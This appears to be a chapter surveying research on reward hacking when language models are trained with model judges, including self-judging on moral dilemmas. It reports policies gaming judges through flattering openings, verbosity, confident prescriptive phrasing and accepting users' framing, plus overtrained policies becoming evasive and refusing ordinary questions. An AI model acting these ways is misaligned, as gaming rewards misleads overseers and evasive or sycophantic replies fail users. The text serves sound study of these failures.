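In other experiments, policies learned such habits without anyone planting a preference. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained models to be honest, using a lie detector to decide which replies needed a careful labeller. Their smallest Qwen3 policy learned to open nearly every reply with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". Many of these replies were truthful, and the researchers think the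 policy had learned an opening that scored well whatever came after it. The scores came from a copy of the same Qwen3 model that had been trained on the labelled pairs as a reward model, rather than from a model prompted to judge. The case is still relevant to moral training because the policy had learned to sound conscientious. The larger Llama policies showed only mild habits, such as opening with "Certainly".

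In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) give the clearest case of a policy learning to please its own model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation, and used the same model as the judge. The judge scored each prediction on how similar its meaning was to the person's real reply and how much of that reply's information it included. The reward rose steadily, to about 1.8 out of 2 when the policy could reason before replying. But when two people compared 100 of its replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which, they never preferred the policy's, although it had won 36.5% of such comparisons before training.

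The replies had become long and excessively polite, full of reassurance and repeated details from the conversation. Gandhi and colleagues tried filters and a reward based on length, but the policy found other tricks. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but that model is both unrelated to the policy and far more capable, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model family from that of ability.

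Judging everyday replies is easier than judging moral advice, and this judge was even given the real reply. Gandhi and colleagues had also checked the judge beforehand on 100 samples, where its scores correlated with Claude's at above 0.5 on both of the qualities they later rewarded. That agreement did not show how the policy would exploit the judge.

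## A policy trained on its own verdicts about moral arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a policy at Google DeepMind on moral dilemmas, using the policy's own verdicts as the reward. They had no reference to check those verdicts against, whereas Zhou had published solutions and Gandhi's team had records of what people had said. They expected a model that argues well to judge well too, so they rewarded the quality of its arguments, whatever conclusion it reached. Then they tested it on moral tasks it hadn't trained on. The study appeared in October 2026, and nobody seems to have replicated it yet.

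### Dilemmas with no easy compromise

The dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. Gemma-4 31B, a larger model of the policy's generation, picked them out of the text and translated each one into logic, as a premise P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together, then checked three conditions:

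- P and D₁ can both be true.
- P and D₂ can both be true.
- P, D₁ and D₂ can't all be true.

A person in such a situation can fulfil either duty but not both. The researchers wanted to stop the policy from earning reward with trivial compromises. Of 185 candidate dilemmas, 156 passed.

The solver checks only the translation of the story. It catches careless translations. It would reject even the example in the researchers' own extraction prompt, about a man who steals bread for a starving child, because the premise asserts the theft, which contradicts the duty not to steal.

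The question about Saturday's drive would pass, since the user can't both keep the secret and warn the parents. But the solver treats both duties as absolute, so only the judge can decide whether preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues give this kind of weighing as an example of what their method leaves out.

Each dilemma appeared in five prompts, one for each ethical framework: Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. This made 780 prompts in total. Each prompt described the policy as a scholar of its framework and called for "a clear, principled, and justified recommendation", so the policy had to argue from an assigned position.

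### A tournament between eight answers

The policy was the 4B model, a small Gemma-4 model. For each prompt it wrote eight answers, with thinking text before each one. The same model then compared every pair of answers in both orders, which took 56 comparisons per prompt. If its preference changed with the order, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

The judge's prompt described an expert on argument quality, not a wise or impartial person, so this judge isn't a simulated idealized rater. The researchers told it to consider 15 criteria in three groups: logic, rhetoric and dialectic (how far an argument helps resolve the issue, for instance by answering objections). The judge named a winner for each group and one overall, and only the overall verdict counted towards the reward. The researchers also told it to ignore length and writing style beyond what the criteria required. But the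 criteria included clarity, emotional appeal and persuasiveness, so the researchers' standard counts some aspects of style as quality.

To turn the comparisons into scores, the researchers estimated a strength s for each answer, using a model of contests that allows for ties:

probability that answer i beats answer j = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + ν × exp(sⱼ))

The number ν is greater than 1, and whatever probability remains after both answers' chances of winning is the chance of a tie. If ν were 2, two equally strong answers would each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. The researchers then applied a length penalty and compared each answer with the other seven:

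reward = strength − 0.3 × (length − average length in the group) / standard deviation of length

training value = reward − average reward of the other seven answers

These strengths measure each of the eight answers only relative to the others. Even if all eight improved greatly, the average reward would hardly move, so a developer can't tell from the reward whether the arguments are getting better.

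Training updated the policy only on the words of its visible answer. The researchers excluded, or "masked", the thinking text because even rewards for the final output can distort a model's reasoning. Training lasted 48 steps, and the policy saw each prompt about twice. The judge always used the policy's current weights, so the two remained the same model.

### The judge before and after training

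The researchers first tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had written and other people had rated. They called a pair resolved if the judge preferred the same argument regardless of which was shown first. On resolved pairs, the untrained 4B judge agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time, and the 31B model 80.4%. Both did little better than chance when the human ratings were close, but agreed with people at least 93% of the time when the ratings were furthest apart.

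However, the 4B judge left 33.5% of the pairs unresolved, compared with 10.7% for the larger model. Its choice therefore matched people's preference in both orders for only about 52% of all the pairs. Random guessing would do so for 25%.

Training made this problem worse. Afterward, the 4B judge left 47.3% of the pairs unresolved, mostly because its presentation flips rose from 29.9% to 38.5%. On pairs it resolved both before and after training, its agreement with people barely changed, from 82.4% to 82.2%.

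This validation used only text written by people, so it couldn't show how the judge treats text written by its own model. On the human arguments, the judge's overall verdict matched its verdict on rhetoric most often. On the policy's answers, the overall verdict correlated most strongly with dialectic (0.94) and least with rhetoric (0.53). A developer who relied on the validation would have expected the judge to reward rhetoric most.

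### The style the policy learned

To see how the answers changed, the researchers compared 101 features of layout, grammar and wording in the policy's answers from the first and second times it saw each prompt. They trained the policy three times, once as described and twice with a variation, and 58 features changed in the same direction in all three runs. The policy was already learning the first time it went through the prompts, so the comparison probably understates the total change.

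The policy learned what the researchers call a prescriptive register. Its use of "must" and "should" rose by 1.01 standard deviations. It used "thus" more often, and "because" and concessions such as "though" and "even if" less often. Its sentences became shorter and simpler, and it replaced headings and numbered lists with bold text and bullet points. In the Saturday drive case, an early answer might grant that the promise matters even though the danger to the girl outweighs it, while a later one might say that the user must protect the girl and thus must warn her parents.

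Most of the rise in "must" and "should" accompanied longer answers. After adjusting for length, the researchers estimated the rise at 0.26 standard deviations. "Can", "may" and "might" also became more common under every framework except the Kantian one, which the researchers interpret as the policy becoming decisive without becoming dogmatic. A developer who counted only these last three words would have concluded that the policy was hedging more.

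The policy seems to have learned a way of arguing rather than a moral doctrine. Its style changed in much the same way whichever framework it was arguing from, with 86% of the features moving in the same direction under all five. Kantian vocabulary even fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand in answers to the Kantian prompts.

### Tracing the style to the reward

Within each group of eight answers, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also estimated how much an answer's training value rose when it had more of each feature. This is close to measuring the covariance that sets a feature's growth rate in the theory above.

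The theory's prediction held up fairly well. Half of the features that changed in all three runs had a statistically significant association with the reward, and 82% of those moved in the rewarded direction. Across all features, the correlation between association with the reward and observed change was 0.61. "Must" and "should" had the strongest positive association with the reward. Bullet points were one exception, becoming more common even though answers with more of them scored slightly lower.

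But these associations can't show why the judge preferred the answers with more "must" in them. The word itself may have swayed the judge, or those answers may have more fully followed the instruction to give a clear recommendation. Separating the two explanations would require changing an answer's wording without changing its argument, which the researchers didn't try.

### Why the answers grew despite the penalty

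The average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words during training, although the reward included a length penalty. The penalty roughly offset the judge's preference for longer answers, so they scored about the same as shorter ones in the same group.

The penalty depended on how an answer's length compared with its group's average, so it couldn't stop growth that all the answers shared. If the eight answers to a prompt average 780 words and each grows by 300, each stays the same distance from the average and its penalty doesn't change. To restrain shared growth, a penalty would have to compare lengths with something outside the group, such as a fixed limit or the starting policy's answers.

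That explains why nothing stopped the growth, but not what caused it. The researchers describe the growth as a by-product of the new register, and reject the idea that the policy was gaming the length penalty. The rewarded phrases tended to appear in the policy's longer answers, and masking meant that training could act directly only on the visible answer. They add that GRPO's way of averaging the update over an answer's words may also favour length.

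The researchers are probably right that this wasn't length gaming, since longer answers earned no extra reward. But the register doesn't fully explain the growth either, because those rewards already reflected any phrases that came with the extra words. By the covariance result, the average length should have stayed about level. Masking seems to have contributed, because answers grew by only 17% in a run without it. Averaging the update over an answer's words may have contributed too, since it spreads the penalty for a bad answer over more words when the answer is long.

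### Three tests of moral judgment

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the trained policy on three public benchmarks. One of them, MoralChoice, consists of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the user's terminally ill mother is in constant pain and asks for help to end her life, and the model must choose between helping and refusing. Human annotators agreed on the better action in the low-ambiguity scenarios and disagreed in the high-ambiguity ones, according to *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025). The researchers used 587 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, and checked whether the verdict changed when they reversed the order of the two actions.

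ELEPHANT measures how far a model protects a user's self-image when giving personal advice. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, introduced it, drawing partly on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used 1,391 such posts and reported mainly three measures:

- **Indirectness** is the share of replies that hedge or soften their advice.
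- **Framing acceptance** is the share that adopt the user's assumptions without questioning them. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who was nearly hit by a car while longboarding and asks how to become more fearless. A reply that offers tips accepts the framing, while one that calls the fear reasonable challenges it.
- **Moral sycophancy** is the share of conflicts in which the model sides with whoever is telling the story. As Wang, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, explains, each post has a second version told from the other person's perspective, and a sycophantic model takes the narrator's side in both.

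The third benchmark, *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025), tests how well models understand stories. It contains 709 fables, each with five candidate morals, only one of them right. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat and asks for the promised reward, and the wolf replies that she should be glad to have got her head out of his mouth. The right moral is to expect no reward for serving the wicked. Two of the wrong options are usually morals from other fables, and a model wrote the other two from the characters' traits or the fable's opening lines. Human annotators checked the set.

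The table gives the results in per cent. The last two columns are for the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Random examples | Targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation flips, high ambiguity | 14.3 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Presentation flips, low ambiguity | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Indirectness | 25.5 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 26.8 |
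| Framing acceptance | 5.2 | 7.5 | 81.4 | 29.0 |
| Right moral for the fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | – | – |

After training, the policy was about half as likely to change its verdict when the options were reordered, and it hedged much less. But when a story was told from both perspectives, it sided with the narrator each time about as often as before. It also questioned the user's assumptions less often and chose the right moral for about 22 fewer fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that training can make a model's verdicts more consistent without making them more valid.

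### How much the tests show

Moral sycophancy is the most useful measure for this question, because scoring it requires neither a model judge nor agreement about who was right. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls it the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, since a model that sides with both people in a conflict has made inconsistent judgments. This is usually true, but in some conflicts neither person has done anything wrong. Such cases affect the overall level of measured sycophancy more than the comparison between two versions of one policy.

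A lower indirectness score reflects a change in style and is weak evidence about judgment. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a model answer 50 ELEPHANT prompts in six styles. One style was flattery, and in the other five the model was told to reach the conclusion that the evidence supported. ELEPHANT's scorer marked every reply written as gentle suggestions as indirect, but at most 10% of the replies in the other four evidence-based styles. It marked only 16% of the flattering replies as indirect, so bad advice can still be direct.

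Framing acceptance is harder to interpret, because the user's assumptions are often correct. In the same experiment, the scorer flagged framing acceptance in 70% to 96% of the well-founded replies and 96% of the flattering ones. In Cheng and colleagues' data, human advisers accepted the user's framing 60% of the time. So an increase from 5.2% to 7.5% doesn't by itself show that the advice got worse.

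The untrained and trained models also scored their own replies for framing and indirectness. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues checked these scores by having the 31B model score the same replies. It marked framing acceptance in 54.3% of the untrained model's replies and 58.6% of the trained model's. These rates differed from the self-scored ones by a factor of about ten, but both sets rose after training. The researchers rely only on the direction of the change, which seems right, though a judge from another model family would have been a better check.

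The researchers call MORABLES, the fable benchmark, the only one of the three with an unambiguous standard of correctness. It can show that training damaged some ability of the policy. But finding a fable's lesson is a different task from deciding whether to break a promise, and a policy could get worse at one while getting better at the other.

### A more decisive kind of bias

Hedging fell in this experiment, though a developer might have expected it to rise. This fits the audits in which judges gave hedged factual answers lower scores, but the prompts may have mattered just as much. The policy was told to give a clear recommendation, and the judge was told to consider whether the argument helped to resolve the issue. A judge told to prefer what a polite and friendly person would say might have made the policy hedge more. The rewarded style depends on the judge and its instructions, so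 a developer has to measure it for each combination.

The policy kept its sympathetic manner after training but gave firmer advice. By its own scoring, it reassured or validated the user in 98.1% of its ELEPHANT replies before training and 97.6% after. The 31B model's scores also barely changed.

That combination is risky when the user has described the situation wrongly. Suppose the user in the Saturday case had written that the friend's blackouts were just tiredness and that her only worry was whether to keep her word. A decisive policy that accepted this description might tell her she must keep her promise. It would give the same verdict however she ordered the options, and it would never ask about the blackouts.

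De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that decisiveness and framing acceptance are linked, because a policy rewarded for reaching verdicts needs premises, and the easiest ones to use are those in the prompt. They haven't tested this by tracking the two measures through training, but their training prompts make it plausible. Each prompt stated the facts, the values in conflict and the framework, so questioning the description would rarely have helped an answer win.

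### Worked examples instead of training

The comparison with worked examples shows that the gain in consistency means little. Putting four randomly chosen examples in the prompt reduced presentation flips on ambiguous scenarios to 4.3%, below the trained policy's rate, and nearly eliminated indirect replies. But the examples also raised framing acceptance to 81.4%, and the model called 103 of the 587 low-ambiguity scenarios irresolvable, compared with 5 without examples.

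The targeted examples showed the model answers that avoided sycophancy or gave the same verdict under different framings. They reduced moral sycophancy to 26.8%, lower than any training run did, but framing acceptance rose to 29.0% and the model called 32 of the low-ambiguity scenarios irresolvable. The examples had an advantage over training because they came from held-out parts of MoralChoice and ELEPHANT, so they also showed the model what an answer to those tests looks like. Even so, the results show that this small model could judge conflicts more impartially than it usually did, though the self-judged reward did little to encourage this.

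### Two variations of the training run

In one variation, the researchers also applied the training updates and the length penalty to the thinking text. In the other, they replaced the dilemmas from novels with dilemmas a model invented. The rate of presentation flips stayed low in both runs, but neither run reduced moral sycophancy.

The invented dilemmas produced most of the same register at nearly full strength, so the register didn't come from nineteenth-century prose. Removing the masking weakened the register to about 70% of its strength in the main run and recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points lost on the fables. But the policy trained without masking accepted the user's framing more often than the main run did, by 5.8 points on its own scoring and 6.6 on the 31B model's. It also questioned users' assumptions less on the ELEPHANT posts, even though it thought longer about them.

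Both variations were also more sycophantic than the main run, by 3.7 and 4.6 points. They changed different things but had the same result, so the main run may have been unusual. The researchers trained each version only once, so their confidence intervals cover variation between test questions but not between training runs.

### What the experiment leaves open

No human rated the policy's arguments, so the results still have two possible explanations. The arguments may have improved without bringing better judgment. Or they may only have come to suit the judge, in which case the experiment didn't test whether better arguments help. Only the second would be reward hacking as defined here, because the researchers set out to reward argument quality. The judge's growing instability is a weak reason to suspect reward hacking, because its stable verdicts on human arguments stayed as good as before.

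The experiment also can't show whether the judge's relation to the policy mattered. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues never trained the policy against a fixed judge or one from another model family, and they acknowledge that any judge comparing arguments in this way might have produced the same register. They also say that a judge with the policy's own weights might prefer familiar text.

That preference would work differently here than in the audits of self-preference, because all eight answers came from the same model. A judge that simply favoured its own text would have no basis for choosing among them. It could still prefer the most typical answer, which would strengthen the policy's existing habits. Running the same tournament with a judge of similar ability from another developer would help to show how much of the register comes from this preference.

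The policy's small size also limits the conclusions. Before training, its judge's verdict changed with the order of the arguments in almost a third of cases. The 31B model was far more stable, so a larger policy judging itself would receive a less noisy training signal. It is unknown whether that policy would learn better judgment or just learn the judge's preferred style more efficiently.

### Other training on moral dilemmas

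An and Du used GRPO to train a small Qwen3 model to choose the action that a given framework favours in ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios. A rule, rather than a model judge, gave 3 points for the favoured action, −1 for the other, and −3 if the choice was unclear. Each keyword associated with the framework added 0.3 points, up to 2 points. Claude Sonnet 4 had decided beforehand which action each framework favoured.

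On 50 new scenarios, a score for agreement with utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964. The score for deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657 by halfway through training and then declined. Training for virtue ethics, which the model already favoured, brought no improvement.

An and Du argue that the keywords can't lead to superficial learning, because they are worth at most 2 points and the right choice is worth 4 more than the wrong one. These values stop the policy from trading a right choice for keywords. But when all the answers in a group choose the same action, only the keywords distinguish them, so training rewards the vocabulary alone. A developer can therefore reward moral style by accident, even with a fixed rule that anyone can inspect. The tests measured only choices, so they can't show whether the reasons also improved.

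Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, used a small Qwen3 model as the judge, with rubrics that people had written for each dilemma. The judge was trained to imitate GPT-5's verdicts and agreed with them on 87% of one set of dilemmas and 69% of another. The most effective training method raised a Qwen2.5 policy's score on the first set from 0.37 to 0.67, and a Llama policy's from 0.44 to 0.69. The paper doesn't state plainly whether GPT-5 or the training judge gave these scores. If it was the training judge, the gains may partly reflect its mistakes.

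The resulting style was quite different from the prescriptive register. One dilemma concerned a fashion blogger whose career would benefit from praising a poor dress. In all six answers the paper describes, policies trained by three methods analysed the situation, listed the pros and cons of two options, and recommended writing an honest but constructive review and speaking to the brand privately. Zhang and colleagues infer from the wider data that good moral answers are more alike than good mathematical ones. But high-scoring answers would also look alike if the rubrics or the judge favoured one template, and the researchers limit their conclusion to the current way of constructing rewards.

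This experiment includes a policy related to its judge (Qwen) and an unrelated one (Llama). The Qwen policy gained 0.30 points and the Llama policy 0.25, as we would expect if being related to the judge helped. However, the Qwen policy had only been pretrained, while the Llama policy was already an assistant and started from a higher score, so the Qwen policy had more room to improve under any judge.

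## What developers have reported about their own models

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small research model. Developers also use model feedback to train the assistants they release, and some have described the habits those assistants picked up. These accounts cover training at full scale, but each developer chose what to disclose. No developer reports training the same policy against an unrelated judge, so the accounts can at most link a habit to the reward, not to the judge's being from the same model family. Only some make the link to the reward convincingly.

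### Reassurance for hostile questions

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues reported that policies they had trained for too long could respond too harshly to harmful prompts. These policies could also add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one such policy replied that the idea was false and deeply harmful. It then said that it was normal to wonder, that the user was "valued and worthy exactly as you are", and that it was there to listen. The reassurance would fit almost any prompt, and this user hadn't expressed distress.

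The judge is a plausible source of this habit, which appeared on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, where a model made all the judgments of harmlessness. But the policy's reward also reflected human comparisons of helpfulness, and people may like reassurance too. Bai and colleagues attribute the habit to over-training and link it only loosely to the judge. They didn't report how often the phrase appeared or whether the feedback model preferred replies that contained it.

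Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive replies, and they found that drawing on all sixteen principles made the preference model's scores more robust. Training the preference model on the judge's probabilities worked much better than recording a plain win or loss. When the judge reasoned step by step, however, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, because it had already named a winner in its reasoning. They therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

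The size of the effect follows from the way a preference model turns probabilities into scores. To match a target probability p, it must score the winner above the loser by

score gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

A target of 99% requires a gap of 4.6 points, and a target of 60% requires 0.41. Under the exponential formula for the best policy, with λ = 1, the first gap multiplies the winner's odds by 99 and the second by only 1.5. The limit therefore weakens the pressure on the policy but does not change which reply the judge prefers. If the judge prefers reassuring replies, the policy still moves towards them, but more slowly. The limit applied only to the model's verdicts, so it probably also gave the human comparisons of helpfulness more influence.

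Bai and colleagues call these improvements qualitative and do not report how often the habit occurred before and after. Anthropic was similarly brief in 2023, when it wrote that models trained this way sometimes "became judgmental or annoying". It added principles to encourage more proportionate responses, including one for choosing the reply that "demonstrates more ethical and moral awareness without sounding excessively condescending". Anthropic took this as a sign that developers can correct such models fairly easily, since they can typically write a principle against any behaviour they dislike.

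That may work for a habit that developers notice and can name. But the added principle still requires the judge to reward a display of moral awareness and corrects only how the reply sounds, so a policy could satisfy it by expressing the same disapproval more warmly.

### One broad principle as the standard

Anthropic found that one broad principle, asking above all for a "wise, peaceful, and ethical" reply, worked remarkably well, while much longer and more specific principles tended to generalize worse. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) took this further in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, building a preference model on the single idea of doing what is best for humanity.

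They expressed the idea in nine ways. In one, the judge has to decide what someone "who deeply loves humanity" would prefer, and in another, what someone who cares only about human welfare would prefer. A judge with these instructions is close to a simulated idealized rater, and the first description includes love, which Firth left off his list.

A large pretrained model compared pairs of replies to 97,706 prompts about an AI's desire for power, its wish to survive and similar traits. Kundu and colleagues then trained three policies for 500 steps each. All three started from the same partly trained assistant and saw the same prompts, but each had a different preference model:

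- The first learned only from the good-for-humanity verdicts.
- The second learned from the same verdicts and an equal number of human comparisons of helpfulness.
- The third learned from human comparisons of helpfulness and a model's comparisons of harmlessness, much as in *Constitutional AI*.

The broad principle brought real gains. Crowdworkers found the second policy as helpful as the third and nearly as harmless, although its judge had no explicit rules about toxic or illegal content. On multiple-choice tests, both good-for-humanity policies expressed less desire for power, wealth and survival than the third. These results are better evidence than a rise in the reward, because the reward came from neither the crowdworkers nor the tests.

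The first policy, trained without human comparisons, performed best around step 250 and then became evasive. When asked what it would do if others wanted to take away something essential to its survival, it replied that it wasn't designed to advise on complex ethical questions, recommended "trusted human experts", and offered to discuss another topic.

A language model that Anthropic had trained to predict people's harmfulness ratings scored the evasive policy as the least harmful of the three, but crowdworkers found it less and less helpful, and eventually less harmless too. The crowdworkers had instructions to penalize evasion when both replies were harmless, so their ratings and the model's scores measured different things. Still, a developer with only the model's scores would have picked the evasive policy as the safest.

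Kundu and colleagues suspect that the policy became evasive mainly because its preference model had no helpfulness data. The second policy did not become evasive, which supports this explanation, and of the studies described here, this one is the closest to a controlled experiment. But in the second run the researchers also rounded the good-for-humanity verdicts to wins and losses to match the human data. Helpfulness comparisons made by another model might also have worked just as well as human ones.

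Both good-for-humanity policies learned to avoid taking positions. When asked in tests whether they would make various statements about ethics, politics or their own wishes, they almost always answered "No", whichever view the statement expressed. When Kundu and colleagues asked about welcoming immigrants, the second policy said that AI systems shouldn't express opinions on social and moral issues that people should decide.

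The judge's instructions probably explain this. Several of the nine phrasings favour replies in which the AI puts humanity before its own interests, and the prompts behind the verdicts concerned an AI's desires, so disclaiming any preference was a safe way to score well. The policies seem to have extended that disclaimer from their own survival to immigration. This isn't necessarily a fault, since some developers want neutrality on political questions. But it would be strange to say that a policy that declines to take moral positions has learned moral judgment from someone who loves humanity.

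### Rules against flattery and self-praise

The Chinese company Moonshot AI went further in having a model judge itself. In the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Yifan Bai, Yiping Bao and colleagues describe how their model K2 answers open-ended prompts and then acts as a critic, comparing its answers in pairs against a set of rubrics. The team keeps updating the critic on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that better judgment there will carry over to tasks without them. The critic is allowed to weigh most of the rubrics against its own prior preferences.

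The Moonshot team wrote two of the rules specifically to eliminate reward hacking. One forbids opening with a compliment to the user, such as "Good question!". The other targets any sentence that explains why the answer is good or how well it meets the request. Both habits are easy ways to please a judge, and Wang and colleagues included self-praise among the features they planted in their experiments. The Moonshot team may have added the rules because K2 had picked up these habits or because they expected it to. They publish no examples or rates from training, so the rules are only indirect evidence that the habits occurred.

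The team also warns that the rubrics may favour answers that "appear confident and assertive", even on ambiguous or subjective questions, because the critic often penalizes hedges such as "I might be wrong" and it rewards a single clear answer when the user asks for a recommendation. Neither of the two published rules covers hedging, so the full set may be longer, or the team may count a hedge as a form of self-assessment.

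As a result, they write, the model may occasionally overstate its certainty. They don't measure how often, but the prescriptive register that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found more than a year later fits that description. Any judge that followed a ban on hedging would have this effect, so a confident style in K2 wouldn't show that the critic favours its own family's writing.

Moonshot also set a maximum number of tokens for each type of task, and cut off and penalized answers that exceeded it. The self-judged moral experiment had no such limit. Moonshot says the limit made K2's answers more concise but gives no figures.

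K2's answers scored well with both its own critic and human voters. In July 2025 it ranked fifth on the voting site that Pasch used for his study of refusals, based on more than 3,000 votes. But the report doesn't compare K2 with a version trained without self-critique, so we can't tell how much self-critique contributed to this ranking.

### A verbal habit traced to its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a much firmer link between a habit and a reward. After the company launched GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in playful metaphors. Replies to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so on average they used the word about 78 times as often as other replies.

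The personality's instructions alone might have caused this, since they described a "playful and wise AI mentor" and called for playful language. So OpenAI compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with the words higher. According to the covariance result, that tendency should make the words more common.

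OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them. The company thinks later training helped spread the habit, because developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples. It found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. In the same way, a policy rewarded for a solemn tone on moral dilemmas could start using that tone in answers about spreadsheets.

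OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and the habit grew again in that model even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI then added an instruction to the coding tool Codex telling the model to avoid references to creatures.

This evidence links the habit to a reward but not to a judge from the same family. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a prompted model, a reward model trained on human comparisons, or something else. It also doesn't compare otherwise identical training runs with and without the reward.

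Goblins were also unusually easy to find, because a program can count the word "goblin". No failing test drew attention to them, but users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. A program could count "you are valued" just as easily. A tendency to sound more certain, or to accept whatever the user says about a conflict, is harder to find because there is no single word to search for.

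### The same habits from human preferences

Models can learn similar habits when humans are the judges. The assistants Anthropic trained on human comparisons before *Constitutional AI* often answered sensitive questions with canned replies such as "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues attribute this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers. Anthropic researchers have since called the exploitation of biases in reward models "a known issue in frontier models" and named sycophancy as one result.

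In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such biases in reward models that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write rubrics. A second model used each rubric to judge pairs of answers, and the rubric earned more reward the more closely those judgments matched the reward model's preferences. The best rubrics described what the reward model seemed to favour.

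The researchers trained one reward model on the preferences of ordinary users and another on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The first appeared to reward a confident tone and answers that accepted the user's premise. It also rewarded concrete results, even with minor inaccuracies. The second gave more weight to accuracy and directness, and sometimes scored a well-chosen question above a guess.

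The ordinary users preferred a mix of being decisive and accepting the framing given, similar to the mix De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found. If people can reward this mix too, a developer who sees it in a model can't conclude that a judge from the same model family caused it.

The rubrics only approximate the reward models. For ordinary users, they agreed with the reward model on about 76% of new comparisons. Sodhi and colleagues tested whole rubrics rather than the separate claims within them. The two groups also judged different prompts and answers, which may explain some of the contrast. The researchers didn't train an assistant on either reward model to see which habits it would learn.

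Testing whether it matters that the judge comes from the same family as the model being trained would take two training runs with the same starting policy, prompts and principles but judges from different families. In 2023, Kundu and colleagues used the same starting policy and prompts in three runs, and they could have added a fourth using good-for-humanity verdicts from another developer's model.

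## Checking a gain with other judges, rubrics and experts

Repeating a training run with an unrelated judge is expensive, so a developer is more likely to keep the trained policy and have a different scorer grade its answers. If the policy has learned only what raises the original judge's scores, the gain should shrink or disappear when the scorer changes.

### One judge for training, three for checking

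In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. One judge checked each answer against a rubric and supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics to the trained model's answers but had no influence on training.

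The weaker of the two training judges, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on about 92% in both fields.

To separate what the policy was learning from what it could already do, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at new credits. These are criteria that the training judge counts as met now but didn't 25 steps earlier.

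exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

A new credit counts as exploitation only if every panel member rejects it. If 25 steps bring new credits worth 20 points, and the whole panel rejects credits worth 8 of those points, the exploitation rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
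| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak judge's medical run, about two-thirds of the newly earned credit was for things that no panel member found in the answers. This share rose similarly for Qwen policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

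The training judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They credited a criterion when the answer met only some of its parts, credited claims the answer never stated, and accepted a related point in place of the required one. On the question about Saturday's drive, a criterion might ask the answer to explain why the friend's refusal rules out another talk. A judge that makes these mistakes could credit an answer that mentions the refusal and then recommends another talk.

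The policy wasn't related to any of the judges, so the experiment can't show the effect of kinship between policy and judge. The panel wasn't fully independent of the training judges, because GPT-5.4 comes from the same developer as both of them. If GPT-5.4 shares their mistakes, the measured exploitation rate is too low, because a credit counts as exploitation only when all three panel members reject it.

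The rate for the strong judge may be too high. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and scientific experts, gpt-oss-120b matched the experts' marks about as well as the panel members did, so some of the 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes. The weak judge's rise to 65% is harder to explain that way, especially since the HealthBench scores also fell.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

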